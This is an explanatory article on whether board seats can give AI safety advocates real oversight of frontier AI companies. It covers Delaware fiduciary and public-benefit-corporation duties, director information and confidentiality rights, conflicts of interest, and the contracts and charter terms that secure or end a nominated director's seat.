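# Can board representation give safety advocates real oversight of a frontier AI company?

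## What a board seat is and how safety advocates get one

A board of directors is the group with final authority over a company or nonprofit. At several frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI systems, some board seats have gone to people who worried that the technology could do enormous harm, or to people they chose. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, added the head of a charitable funder to its board in 2017. DeepMind, a British laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had an early investor with the same concern. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elect most of its directors.

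Safety advocates seek board seats so that someone who cares more about safety than revenue has a vote on a company's largest decisions. How much that vote matters depends first on what boards do.

### What a board does

Delaware law is the usual reference point in the United States, since most Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board either manages the company's business or, as happens in practice, directs the people who do. Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide for lawyers, divides the job into appointing the officers who run the company day to day, supervising them, and making major decisions such as a sale of the company or a large joint venture. The board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive, who is one of those officers. Stockholders cannot do this themselves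 and have to replace the directors first. The guide cites a 2015 Delaware ruling that stockholders could not use the bylaws, the company's internal rules, to take over the hiring and firing of officers, even if they had enough votes to change those rules.

Boards also oversee risk, but their legal duty to do so is narrow. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure the company has policies for obeying applicable laws, and must monitor whether senior managers follow them. Directors use their own judgement about strategy to decide how to handle dangers that no law yet addresses.

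A single director can do very little alone. Directors of charities act as a body, according to *Duties and Liabilities of Directors of Nonprofits* (2014), and the same holds for companies. One director cannot order an engineer to stop training a model or tell the chief executive to delay a product. Under the Delaware default, each director has one vote, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four people can hold a valid meeting and three of them can bind the company. A lone dissenter has one procedural power. A board can act without meeting only if every member consents in writing, so a single refusal forces the others to meet, though they can then outvote the dissenter.

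Boards often delegate work to a committee, a smaller group of directors that can exercise most of the full board's powers within its remit. The Delaware Code bars committees from a few matters, including changing the bylaws. A committee seat can give a director with a particular concern more influence. On a committee of two, for example, each member has a veto under the default rules. But a director who sits on no important committee may find that the discussion is over by the time the full board meets.

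A board observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but has no vote. Observers are common in private companies. *The Board Observer* (Gasaway and Winter, 2025) reports a survey in which 82% of venture capital funds used them. Microsoft took an observer seat at OpenAI, partly, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2024), because a full directorship might have caused antitrust trouble. A director owes the company a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty on someone else's behalf, and Delaware courts generally give directors unrestricted access to the company's information. An observer owes no such duty and sees only what a contract provides. Gasaway and Winter note that these contracts frequently exclude privileged legal advice and trade secrets, which at an AI company could cover much of what a safety advocate would most want to read.

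A trustee holds property for other people's benefit or, in some trusts, for a stated purpose. Anthropic's trustees hold shares and use them to elect directors. The role itself does not include a board seat, so a trustee influences the company by choosing directors and has no vote on a product launch.

### What directors must pursue

An organisation's legal form determines what goals its directors are supposed to pursue. According to the State of Delaware, directors of an ordinary corporation have wide discretion over how to seek profit but must consider which lawful and ethical course will be best for stockholders. A director who wants to hold back a model can therefore argue that an accident would ruin the company. It would be much harder to persuade the board if an accident would hurt other people but not stockholders.

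A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public benefit named in its charter, its founding legal document. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires the company's directors to balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

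No court had ruled on these duties until July 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery decided a case about a financing deal that would raise investors' share of a PBC's stock from roughly 25% to nearly 85%. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026), the court held that PBC directors must keep balancing all three interests even when they sell control. It also dismissed the claims, because the statute protects any PBC decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it.

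That protection lets a PBC board favour either safety or profit with little fear of a lawsuit. Members of the public have no standing to enforce the balancing duty. Under the Delaware Code, only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce it, or, in a listed company, those with at least $2 million worth if that is less. The PBC form allows a safety-minded director to put safety first, but it does not ensure that the rest of the board will.

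A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors must know its charitable purpose and see that the organisation pursues it, and they answer to the state and federal authorities that regulate charities. The directors may hire managers, but California law, as quoted in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiduciary Duties of a Director*, leaves ultimate direction to the board. In principle, this is the most favourable legal form for a director who wants to put a mission before money.

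### Why a funder would want a seat

A safety-focused funder is a donor or investor who backs an AI company mainly to make its work safer. Such a funder could instead publish research, lobby for regulation or refuse to fund the company.

Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaker, made the fullest case for a seat when it explained its $30 million grant to OpenAI. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially from a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought that planning ten or more years ahead was close to guesswork, and that working closely with a leading laboratory would help it react to whatever happened. I think this second argument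 supports a board seat better, because a director can vote on questions nobody foresaw when the grant was made, while a report or policy proposal is limited to the problems its writers foresaw.

Safety advocates gain little influence by refusing to invest when others will invest instead. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype and invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). Refusing to invest has since become even less effective. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would raise at least $56 billion before fees, so much that no safety-focused funder's absence would be noticeable.

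A seat also has drawbacks. Directors generally have to keep the company's information confidential, so a funder that takes a seat gives up some freedom to publish what it learns. The funder's money also helps the company build faster. Tallinn welcomed Anthropic as a safety-focused company but saw that one more competitor might speed up the race. By the time he spoke to Semafor, he had concluded that his plan to steer companies through investment had failed, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power that developers may use to train new models.

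### Four routes to a seat

A funder can make a board seat a condition of a grant. Open Philanthropy got its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board through a 2017 grant. A nonprofit issues no shares, so a donation carries no votes, and the donor's seat depends on an agreement with the people already in charge.

An investor can negotiate a board seat as part of an investment contract. Jaan Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board as an "investor director", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn*, although his fund ended up with only about 1% of the company, as he wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. An investor's influence over a seat can therefore far exceed the size of its stake, but it depends on bargaining power when the deal is made. Gasaway and Winter observe that the lead investor in a funding round may get the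 right to name a director, while the others generally get an observer or quarterly updates, and that founders have grown more reluctant to give up seats. An investor can also propose someone else as director, as Tallinn did when he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round and argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy to join the board in his place.

A company can also create a special class of shares with the right to elect directors and give those shares to a trust. Delaware law allows this and normally lets only the holders of that class remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board through its Class T stock, which carries no economic rights.

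The last route is an invitation from a self-perpetuating board, one whose members choose their own successors. OpenAI's original nonprofit board filled its seats this way. An advocate who joins can help choose the next director, and no stockholder can interfere. But nobody outside can easily correct such a board either. Karnofsky, who has served on many nonprofit boards, wrote in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* that they have great power, unclear responsibility and almost no accountability.

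These routes can overlap. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's trustees hold a special class of shares and also appoint their own successors, much as a nonprofit hospital's directors do. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who wrote it, were the company's outside lawyers when it designed the arrangement.

### Four tests of a seat

A nominated director is one chosen by a particular party, such as a funder or a trust. However that director reaches the board, four things determine whether the seat can constrain the company: information, votes, persistence and resistance to threats of departure.

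Information comes first because a director cannot object to a decision that nobody has mentioned. The right of access helps only a director who knows what to ask for. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, so a director can meet every legal duty while knowing little beyond management's account. A seat passes this test if the director hears about a failed safety evaluation, a serious security breach or a risky release before the company commits itself, and has a source of information the chief executive does not control, such as staff or outside testers. A contractual right to this information is not enough if the director still learns of a launch from the news.

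A seat passes the voting test if the director can reliably win a majority for motions that the chief executive opposes, or holds a veto secured by the charter or a contract. On a seven-person board with all members present, a safety-minded director needs three colleagues to carry a motion. A long run of unanimous votes for things management already wanted doesn't show whether the seat passes.

Persistence means that the seat continues to provide oversight after a dispute or a change of occupant. Under the ordinary Delaware rule, holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director without giving a reason, and whoever can change the size of the board may be able to add seats until the director's vote hardly matters. To pass this test, a seat must be protected from the people its occupant may need to oppose. Oversight is also lost if a director resigns and the replacement has no particular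 interest in safety.

The remaining test for a board seat is whether the board's decision can stand when employees threaten to leave over it. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they cannot make employees stay, and an AI company without its researchers is worth very little to anyone, including people who hoped to make it safer. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, then took him back within days as most of the staff threatened to leave. Withstanding such a threat probably requires a credible replacement leader and enough staff and funders willing to carry on. A board fails this test if it reverses its decision only to keep the company from losing its staff, but not if it changes its mind because it has learned something new.

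Outsiders can rarely observe any of this because boards meet in private. A board that has never publicly opposed its chief executive may have agreed with every decision or given way each time. The few conflicts that became public are therefore important evidence, as is the longer record of nominated directors in other industries.

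## Whom a nominated director must serve, and when they must step aside

Under Delaware law, a nominated director owes the same loyalty as every other director to the company and its stockholders as a whole, and breaches that duty by putting the nominator first. This makes a board seat less useful to a funder that wants to give its director orders, but it also protects a director who does not follow them.

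### The duty of loyalty

Footprint, an Arizona company that develops biodegradable food packaging, raised about $90 million in 2019 and early 2020 from roughly 80 friends-and-family investors. Their Class A stock would be paid first if the company failed or was sold. They could name one director, and the company could not weaken their rights unless that director voted for the change. They chose Brian Krzanich, a former chief executive of Intel. According to their complaint, the company then amended the agreement five times without telling them, created new stock that ranked above theirs, and in 2023 approved a rescue financing under which they would recover 4% of their money if the company sold for $1.2 billion. Krzanich had voted for the share issues and the deals that led to that financing.

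The investors sued, arguing that their contract implied a promise that their own director would act in their interests and oppose anything that harmed them. J. Travis Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about the state's companies, dismissed the claim in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc* (Laster, 2026). The contract did not mention the director's duties, but there was no gap for a court to fill because Delaware law already supplies them. Directors serve the stockholders collectively, whatever special rights some of them hold. Delaware does not generally recognise a "constituency director", the legal term for a director who serves only one group. A contract that created one would make the director answer to both that group and the stockholders as a whole, whose interests could easily diverge. The investors thought it absurd that their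 director might vote against them, but Laster found it unreasonable to expect otherwise.

In a separate ruling in May, the court did let them pursue some claims that directors had breached their duties to the company, according to Foley & Lardner's *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int'l Holdco, Inc* (2026). But a nominator who brings such a claim has to do so as any other stockholder would.

*In re Trados* (2013) raised the opposite problem. Directors linked to venture capital funds sold the software company Trados for $60 million. The managers, the funds and the other preferred stockholders received all of it, and the common stockholders got nothing. As Laster recalls in *Guilbeau*, the court applied its strictest standard, entire fairness, because the directors had pursued the interests of the stockholders who appointed them. The directors still won because the common stock had been worthless before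 the sale.

A safety-focused funder might negotiate a contract that bars the release of a powerful model unless the funder's director agrees. If that director studies the evidence and approves the release, *Guilbeau* suggests that the funder has no claim merely because it would have refused, so its main protection is its choice of director.

In a second case that spring, *Zync, Inc. v. Porsche Investments Management, S.A.*, Laster (2026) explained that directors act in bad faith when they intentionally pursue any purpose other than the company's best interests, whatever their motive. In an ordinary corporation, then, a director who blocks a profitable product solely to protect strangers has the same legal problem as one who blocks it out of spite. The director needs a reason connected to the company, such as the cost of an accident or the loss of customers' trust.

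### Public benefit corporations and nonprofits

A safety advocate has a stronger legal position on the board of a PBC, because sections 362 and 365 of Delaware's corporation law impose the balancing duty described earlier. Greco and Guarnera (2026) write in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that ordinary directors, unlike PBC directors, may consider other groups only as a means of increasing value for stockholders. A PBC director can openly argue for a delay on the grounds that it would protect the public, even though it costs stockholders money.

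The director still owes this duty to the company. They must pursue the benefit named in the charter, which may differ from the funder's idea of safety, and must also give real weight to the stockholders' financial interests.

Section 365(b) also poses a difficulty for nominated directors, because it protects only informed and disinterested decisions from lawsuits. In the July 2026 case about a PBC financing, the stockholders conceded that the committee members who approved the deal had no conflicting interests, so the court did not have to decide what "disinterested" means for a director with a second employer. A director paid by a funder cannot count on the same concession. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to show in their minutes how they considered each of the three interests. A safety-minded director has good reason to insist on this, because otherwise the board may treat public harm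 as considered without ever discussing it.

A nonprofit's directors owe loyalty to the organisation and its charitable purpose. A donor who obtained a board seat through a grant therefore has no more right to the director's vote than Footprint's investors had to Krzanich's. Because a nonprofit has no stockholders, the director can vote to give up revenue or even close the organisation if that would best serve the mission. If the donor and the director interpret the mission differently, the director must follow their own judgement.

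### What a director may see

A director's right to company information is close to unlimited. In *Kalisman v. Friedman*, Laster (2013) held that each director may see whatever the others see, including privileged legal advice, which is confidential and normally unavailable to outsiders even in court. The directors jointly oversee the company, so they are joint clients of the board's lawyers, and a majority cannot choose which directors to inform.

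Jason Kalisman sat on the board of Morgans Hotel Group and had co-founded its largest common stockholder. In March 2013, after that stockholder announced it would nominate its own board candidates, the other directors began work on a major restructuring. Kalisman asked what was happening, and the company told him nothing was under way. On a Friday he received notice that the board would vote the next day, along with eleven documents totalling 385 pages. On Saturday afternoon the committee handling the matter, which included him, formed a subcommittee without him. The full board approved the deal later that day over his objection.

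Laster identified three situations in which a board may withhold privileged information from a director.

- The director agreed to the limit beforehand. The courts have not settled how far such an agreement can go.
- The board openly appointed a special committee, with the excluded director's knowledge. The committee can hire its own lawyers and keep their advice to itself, at least while it needs to for its work.
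- The director and the company have become such clear opponents that the director can no longer reasonably expect the board's lawyers to be acting for them.

Kalisman won access to everything up to the Saturday meetings, but the company could withhold later advice about the deal. The company had also argued that he might misuse what he learned. Laster held that suspicion was not enough to deny him access, though concrete evidence might have been. He also held that the company could sue Kalisman if he did misuse the information. Wachtell Lipton, a law firm, reports that the court later found, on a preliminary record, that the board had deprived Kalisman of his right to participate.

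All of this mainly helps a safety advocate who knows that a decision is coming, and directors don't always know. OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The three exceptions also let a determined majority lawfully exclude a critic by openly forming a safety or release committee without them.

The right of access also depends on keeping the seat. *This Period at a Glance* (Chancery Pulse, 2026) reports that the Court of Chancery dismissed a former director's suit for company records in 2026 because stockholders had removed him before he filed it. A director who suspects that management is hiding a failed evaluation should therefore sue before the majority stockholders remove them.

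### What a director may tell the nominator

A director's right to read a document does not include a right to share it. In *Icahn Partners LP v. deSouza*, Fioravanti (2024) drew on three decades of cases to identify two circumstances in which Delaware courts have let directors share confidential information with an affiliated stockholder. In the first, the stockholder put the director on the board through a contract or its own voting power. In the second, the director controls the stockholder or owes it a fiduciary duty, as the manager of an investment fund does.

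Ira Weiss, the director in *Hyde Park v. FairXchange* (2023), managed two venture capital funds that, together with the other preferred stockholders, had a contractual right to a seat on FairXchange's board. After he disagreed with his fellow directors about an offer for the company, the other preferred stockholders removed him. The company was later sold, and his funds went to court over the value of their shares. Reed Smith's *Inside the Circle of Confidentiality* explains that the company could not withhold from the funds the legal advice produced while Weiss was a director. The court reasoned that Weiss could not avoid sharing what he knew with the funds because he ran them. Weil's *Representing a Portfolio Company* adds that a majority cannot cut off a dissenting director's information without a process the law recognises.

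Carl Icahn, an investor known for campaigns to change company boards, tried to extend the rule and failed. His funds owned about 1.4% of Illumina, a genetics company, whose stockholders elected one of his employees, Andrew Teno, to the board in 2023. Teno gave Icahn's funds confidential legal advice, which they used in a lawsuit against the other directors. Fioravanti struck the passages that drew on that advice from the complaint. Icahn had no contractual right to the seat and too few votes to fill it, and Teno was an ordinary employee with no control over the funds. Teno had also agreed to a code of conduct that barred him from sharing the company's secrets. The Delaware Supreme Court declined to hear an early appeal, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists*.

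How much a safety-focused funder can learn from its director therefore depends on how it obtained the seat. An investor with a contractual right to name a director is in a good position. Anthropic's Trust, which elects directors with its own votes, appears to be too, unless those directors have agreed to tighter rules. Someone who joined a self-perpetuating board by invitation would have a much weaker case for briefing their employer. A donor whose grant agreement gives it a seat falls somewhere between, because the Delaware cases all concern stockholders.

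Together, *Icahn* and *Zync* could leave a funder's junior employee who sits on a board with a conflict of interest but no right to brief the funder. In *Zync*, Laster treated an investor's employee as owing fiduciary duties to his employer, which gave him a conflict. In *Icahn*, Teno's job did not make him enough of a fiduciary to share information with his employer. The two judges were, however, answering different questions.

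Even when a director may share confidential information with the stockholder that nominated them, Fioravanti notes that the stockholder cannot pass it to others or trade freely on it.

In Canada, by contrast, a nominee director must keep confidential information from the nominator unless the company consents, so investors who want reports have to negotiate for them. In Britain, where Jaan Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement and promote the success of the company. A nominee may listen to the nominator but cannot simply obey. The company can adjust some of these duties through its constitution. As in Canada, it must normally agree before a nominee shares its confidential information.

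### Conflicts of interest

A dual fiduciary owes loyalty to two organisations, and Delaware law does not relax either duty because of the other. The duties conflict only when the organisations' interests diverge.

Zync was a startup that made in-car entertainment software. Porsche invested $2.9 million, took one of three board seats, and obtained a rule that Zync could not raise money without the approval of Porsche's director. Porsche appointed one of its employees, Christian Knörle. According to Zync's complaint, Knörle refused to consider a $10 million funding round without instructions from his superior at Porsche, waited months, and then voted against it. He later held up a second deal in the same way. Meanwhile, he pressed the founder for a draft of Zync's contract with Mercedes, a Porsche competitor. Zync ran out of money and shut down.

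In May 2026 Laster let Zync's claims against Knörle and Porsche go forward. He had to assume the allegations were true, and nobody has yet proved them. Porsche argued that it would have been irrational to destroy its own investment. Laster answered that keeping useful technology from competitors could have been worth far more to Porsche than its stake in Zync. A court could reason the same way about a funder with a small stake in one AI company and a large stake in another.

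Knörle's position was common. According to The D&O Diary's *Calumet and VC Board Designee Risk* (2026), investors often nominate their own partners or employees, who are paid by the investor and report to it.

Directors may still lawfully consult whoever nominated them. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) describes a family business whose chief executive was at odds with his sisters, who had appointed three outside directors to the five-member board. He had previously kept power by organising an employee walkout and a customer boycott, and seemed ready to do so again. The outside directors consulted the sisters, quietly hired lawyers and public relations firms, and removed him. After a trial, the court upheld the decision because the directors had first tried to work with him and had acted in good faith for the company. The case is encouraging for a safety-minded majority facing the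 same threat, but it concerns only whether the directors could lawfully act, and a court cannot order staff to stay.

Recusal means stepping out of a discussion or vote because of a conflict. Delaware has no general rule requiring conflicted directors to recuse themselves. Laster notes in *Zync* that a dual fiduciary keeps the authority to act but faces a greater risk of liability. Mayer Brown suggests that conflicted directors consider abstaining, since a director who abstains generally cannot be liable for approving a bad deal, provided they did not negotiate or promote it.

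In 2025 Delaware rewrote section 144 of its corporation law, which covers transactions that involve a conflict of interest. A director now has a conflict when the company does business with an organisation in which the director has a financial interest or holds a position such as officer or partner. The deal is generally safe from challenge if disinterested stockholders or a majority of the disinterested directors approve it, or if it is fair to the company. The statute also provides that a nomination by an interested party does not by itself show that a director lacks independence, which helps nominees who are not on the nominator's staff.

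The section covers transactions, so it would apply if a company bought computing power from its safety funder. A decision to release a model usually has no party on the other side, so it falls under the more general duty of loyalty, which gives the director much less certainty.

### Ties to a rival laboratory

AI safety is a small field, and its members often have friends, former colleagues or spouses at several laboratories. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to a co-founder of Anthropic, and Shivon Zilis, who has children with Elon Musk, both had such ties while on OpenAI's board. Critics can argue that a director with these ties must step aside from the most important decisions.

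Directors should step aside from some decisions. A director whose spouse owns a large share of a rival, for example, should stay out of any vote on merging with, contracting with or suing that rival. Delaware courts treat close family relationships as classic evidence of divided loyalty. Federal antitrust law generally bars one person from being a director or officer of two large competing companies at once, even if that person recuses themselves from decisions involving both.

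Safety decisions are harder because a six-month delay may prevent an accident but also give a rival six months to catch up. Even if the director's motive is honest, a plaintiff could describe the vote much as Zync described Knörle's, as a delay that hurt the company and helped a competitor. The law does not require the director to leave the room. The director may disclose the tie and explain how the vote serves the company's interests or, in a PBC, its public benefit. In a PBC, however, the director would risk losing the protection of section 365(b), which covers only disinterested decisions. Knowing and agreeing with people at the rival is a much weaker ground for exclusion than having a salary or a large shareholding there.

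The effect of a recusal also depends on the size of the board and on the motion. Suppose all seven directors attend and the safety director opposes a release. Under the Delaware default, the release needs four votes whether the safety director stays or leaves, so a recusal only deprives the board of that director's argument. A motion to delay the release needs three other supporters if the safety director votes for it, and four if the safety director leaves. On a board of six, the safety director's recusal lowers the number of votes needed for release from four to three, while a motion to delay needs three other supporters either way. A director who stays but abstains still counts as present, so an abstention in practice has the same effect as a vote against.

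The claim overstates the law, but it describes a real weakness. Colleagues who want to exclude a critical director can use the tie to press for recusal or to justify a committee without that director, and a cautious director may agree just to avoid a lawsuit. A funder can reduce the problem by nominating someone who neither works for a rival nor has money in one. Mayer Brown also notes that stockholders are usually better off holding a veto themselves than giving it to a director, because stockholders have more freedom to act in their own interest.

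### An invented example

Nadia works for a safety-focused funder that invested in an AI company. The company is a public benefit corporation with seven directors, and the funder's contract lets it name one of them. An engineer tells her that a new model gave detailed help with a biological weapon in an internal test, and that the company plans to release the model in ten days.

She may ask for the test results, the reports of any outside evaluators and the legal advice the board has received about the release. She should ask in writing and name the documents, because a vague question makes it easier to give her the answer Kalisman got. If management refuses, she can sue for access while she remains a director.

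Nadia may vote against the release, and may propose a delay or a second evaluation by outsiders, but she has to reach that view herself. If she tells the board that she cannot decide until her employer approves, she starts to resemble Knörle. A funder that instructs her to do something it knows will harm the company risks liability for aiding her breach. It may also have trouble claiming ignorance, since Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that in the second *Guilbeau* ruling the court attributed the directors' knowledge to the funds they came from.

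She can ask for the minutes to record her dissent, her reasons and the warnings the board received. She can also send the other directors a memorandum. Neither will stop the release, but if the model later causes harm, no director will be able to claim they were unaware of the risk.

A nominated director can probably tell the funder what she learns on the board, because the funder has a contractual right to fill her seat. Before doing so, she needs to check whether she has signed a confidentiality agreement or a code of conduct like Teno's, and she should be especially careful with any privileged advice the board gave her. The funder may then press its case with the chief executive or use its own contractual rights, but it may not pass the information to a journalist or another laboratory.

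Nadia generally cannot tell the public, because a leak would breach her duty of confidentiality even if she was right about the danger. If she goes to a regulator, her protection would depend on the statute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but probably not outside directors. She needs her own lawyer before she contacts a regulator.

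Resignation gives her one more lawful way to be heard. If the company is listed in the United States and she resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, securities rules require it to disclose the disagreement and file any letter she sent about it. She could state her objection in that letter without revealing technical secrets. No such rule applies at a private company, and the public may learn only that she has left. Either way, the funder loses its director just before the release, and Nadia can no longer get inside information about what happens afterwards.

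### What case law leaves out

These cases were fights over money between people who could afford to sue, and none involved a director who tried to stop a dangerous product. In *Guilbeau* and *Zync*, the judge was ruling only on allegations. The cases establish that a nominated director may demand the evidence, argue with the chief executive and vote no. The law gives nearly as much protection to a director who reads the papers, trusts management and votes yes every time. Such directors rarely end up in court, so we cannot learn from the cases how common they are. Directors' willingness to use these freedoms may depend more directly on who can remove them from the board than on legal doctrine.

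## The contracts and charter terms that keep a seat or end it

The document that created the seat determines who can remove a nominated director or replace one who leaves. Some documents give that power to the funder, while others leave it with the people the director may have to oppose. In the second case, the funder may not notice until the first serious dispute.

### From a promise to a class of stock

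An informal promise is the weakest arrangement. If a chief executive promises a funder that it will always have someone on the board, but nobody writes this down, the funder would struggle to enforce it. A chief executive does not elect directors and cannot commit the stockholders who do. If those stockholders change their minds, they can remove the director, and the company's usual rules decide who fills the vacancy.

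A grant condition puts the promise of a board seat in writing, so in principle the donor can enforce it as a contract. In practice the donor's main remedy is to stop paying, which is no longer possible after the last instalment. The nonprofit's bylaws still determine who can remove the director and fill the vacancy. On a self-perpetuating board, the other directors do both. The donor and nonprofit can agree to amend the condition, and unless the condition says otherwise, the donor has little claim to a seat once the grant ends.

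Investors in start-ups nearly always use a voting agreement, in which stockholders promise one another to vote for particular directors. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), an American trade body, publishes templates that lawyers adapt. In the 2023 version of NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement*, everyone who signs must vote all their shares for whomever a named investor designates. The investor can have its director removed by written request, but the other signatories cannot remove that director on their own, except for cause if the parties choose to allow it. If the director leaves, the seat stays empty until the investor names a successor. NVCA's templates have changed since 2023, so a recent deal may differ in detail.

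So although a funder cannot order its director to vote a certain way, it can replace one whose votes it dislikes.

Any party to the template agreement can ask a court to order the others to comply. An optional clause also lets the company's president and the board's chair cast the votes of a stockholder who breaks the agreement, but a safety-focused funder might well be in dispute with those people. According to NVCA's notes, some lawyers doubt anyone would use the clause in a real dispute, because misusing it could be risky.

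A voting agreement binds only those who sign it, so the template requires the company to make new preferred investors join. The company, the founders' group and the investors can amend it, with each group deciding by a set percentage of its shares, so a small funder could easily be outvoted. Its seat is safe only if the agreement also requires the funder's consent to any change to that seat. The template includes this protection, and NVCA warns drafters not to forget it. Careless changes to the standard wording can also be expensive. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Supreme Court Interprets Private Company Voting Agreement* describes a $7.4 million financing in which the parties rewrote parts of the form and their dispute over what they had agreed reached that court. The firm advises drafters to state clearly whether each share or each person gets a vote.

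An investors' rights agreement is a contract between investors and the company. According to Nixon Peabody's *NVCA Investor Rights Agreement*, it commonly covers financial information, observer seats, the right to buy shares in later rounds, and a list of actions that need approval from the directors elected by the preferred stockholders. Investors can enforce these terms directly against the company, and the company and a set majority of investors can typically amend them. The agreement generally leaves the election, removal and replacement of directors to the voting agreement or the charter. It therefore protects a seat less than a voting agreement does, but it can give the director in that seat much more power.

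The strongest way to secure a seat is a class of stock that elects its own director. Because the right is in the charter, it binds every stockholder, including those who never signed a contract. Under NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, only a majority of the class can remove its director without cause, and the seat stays vacant until the class fills it. Amending the charter requires approval from the board and the stockholders. The template's protective provisions also require consent from holders of a set percentage of the preferred stock for this and other listed actions. If the company ignores these terms, the class's holders can sue and argue that the resulting act is void as well as a breach of contract.

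A class right is much less secure when the class has many members. A funder with a tenth of the preferred stock cannot elect the preferred director alone, so start-ups use the charter to create the seat and a voting agreement to determine whose candidate gets it. The other members can also abolish the class by voting to turn all preferred stock into common stock. NVCA's notes cite a 2012 case in which an investor without a blocking vote failed to stop such a conversion, and a 2019 ruling that protective provisions did not cover a merger that replaced preferred stock with common stock in a new parent company. The safest arrangement is a class that the funder alone holds, with its own vote on conversions and mergers. Anthropic's Trust is the only holder of the company's Class T stock.

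### How seats end

Most investors' seats depend on how much stock they keep. NVCA's voting agreement offers this condition as either a minimum number of preferred shares or a minimum percentage of the company. An investor can fall below a percentage minimum without selling any shares, because a company that raises money by issuing new shares reduces every existing holder's percentage, an effect called dilution.

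Suppose a funder owns 10 million of a company's 100 million shares and may name a director while it holds at least 5%. In each financing round, the company issues new shares equal to 20% of the new total and the funder buys none, so its percentage falls by a fifth.

| Financing rounds completed | Total shares (millions) | Funder's stake | Right to name a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | Yes |
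| 1 | 125 | 8% | Yes |
| 2 | 156.3 | 6.4% | Yes |
| 3 | 195.3 | 5.12% | Yes |
| 4 | 244.1 | 4.10% | No |

The right lapses after the fourth round, even though the funder has sold no shares. To keep it, the funder would have to buy about 0.9% of the company in that round, which would cost about $90 million at a $10 billion valuation and about $900 million at $100 billion. A right to buy shares in later rounds is of little use to a charity that cannot afford them. If the contract had set the minimum at 5 million shares, the funder would have kept its seat through any number of rounds.

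A funder that must hold a minimum number of preferred shares to keep its board seat could still lose the seat if the charter has a "pay-to-play" clause. NVCA's sample version converts some or all of an investor's preferred stock into common stock if the investor does not put enough money into later rounds.

Later funding rounds also reopen the terms of a board seat. The template voting agreement includes wording for replacing an earlier agreement when new investors join. A funder whose consent is necessary can refuse, but it may then have to explain to the founders and staff why it is holding up money they need. The Angel Capital Association's *Angel Fundamentals* notes that investors' seats usually have no term limit, but that changes are customary as later investors bring in their own directors. The Footprint case shows why a funder should also insist on prior notice.

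A funder that winds down and sells its shares to another safety organisation does not automatically pass on its board seat. Under the NVCA's updated model voting agreement, the right to name a director no longer transfers with the shares unless the parties negotiate an exception. Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents and What's Next* (2024) describes this as one of the most important changes to the agreement.

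A public offering can end nearly all of these rights. The template voting agreement terminates when the company completes its first underwritten offering, and investors' rights agreements usually end then too. Under the template charter, an offering that meets the agreed conditions converts all preferred stock to common stock immediately before the offering closes, so the class that elected the director no longer exists. A sale of the company also ends the voting agreement, and the parties may add a fixed expiry date. A funder that wants a seat at a listed company needs a new contract or a class of stock that survives the offering.

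A company can weaken a director's seat without removing anyone by enlarging the board. If it adds four seats to a board of five, a director's one vote in five becomes one in nine. An optional protective provision in NVCA's charter requires the preferred stockholders' consent to change the number of directors or to give any director extra votes. Without such a provision, the bylaws typically let the board set its own size.

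### How far a contract may bind the board

Ken Moelis signed an unusually strong contract with his own investment bank in 2014, one day before the bank went public. According to Quimbee's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, the board needed his approval for virtually any action, and he controlled who sat on committees and could in effect choose most of the directors. Hiatt (2025) calls such contracts "new wave" agreements. In traditional agreements stockholders promise one another how they will vote, but in these the company itself makes the promises, often so that a favoured stockholder can keep control after its stake is diluted. A safety-focused funder might want one for the same reason.

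A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued in 2023. Under Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, the board directs the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. In February 2024 Laster held that the contract took too much of that authority from the board. Akin Gump's *Delaware Chancery's Moelis II Decision Provides Cautionary Tale for Boards and Activists* reports that he objected to the approval rights, the limits on the board's control of its size and membership, and the committee terms, all of which he said belonged in the charter. He let stand Moelis's right to propose candidates and the company's promise to nominate them.

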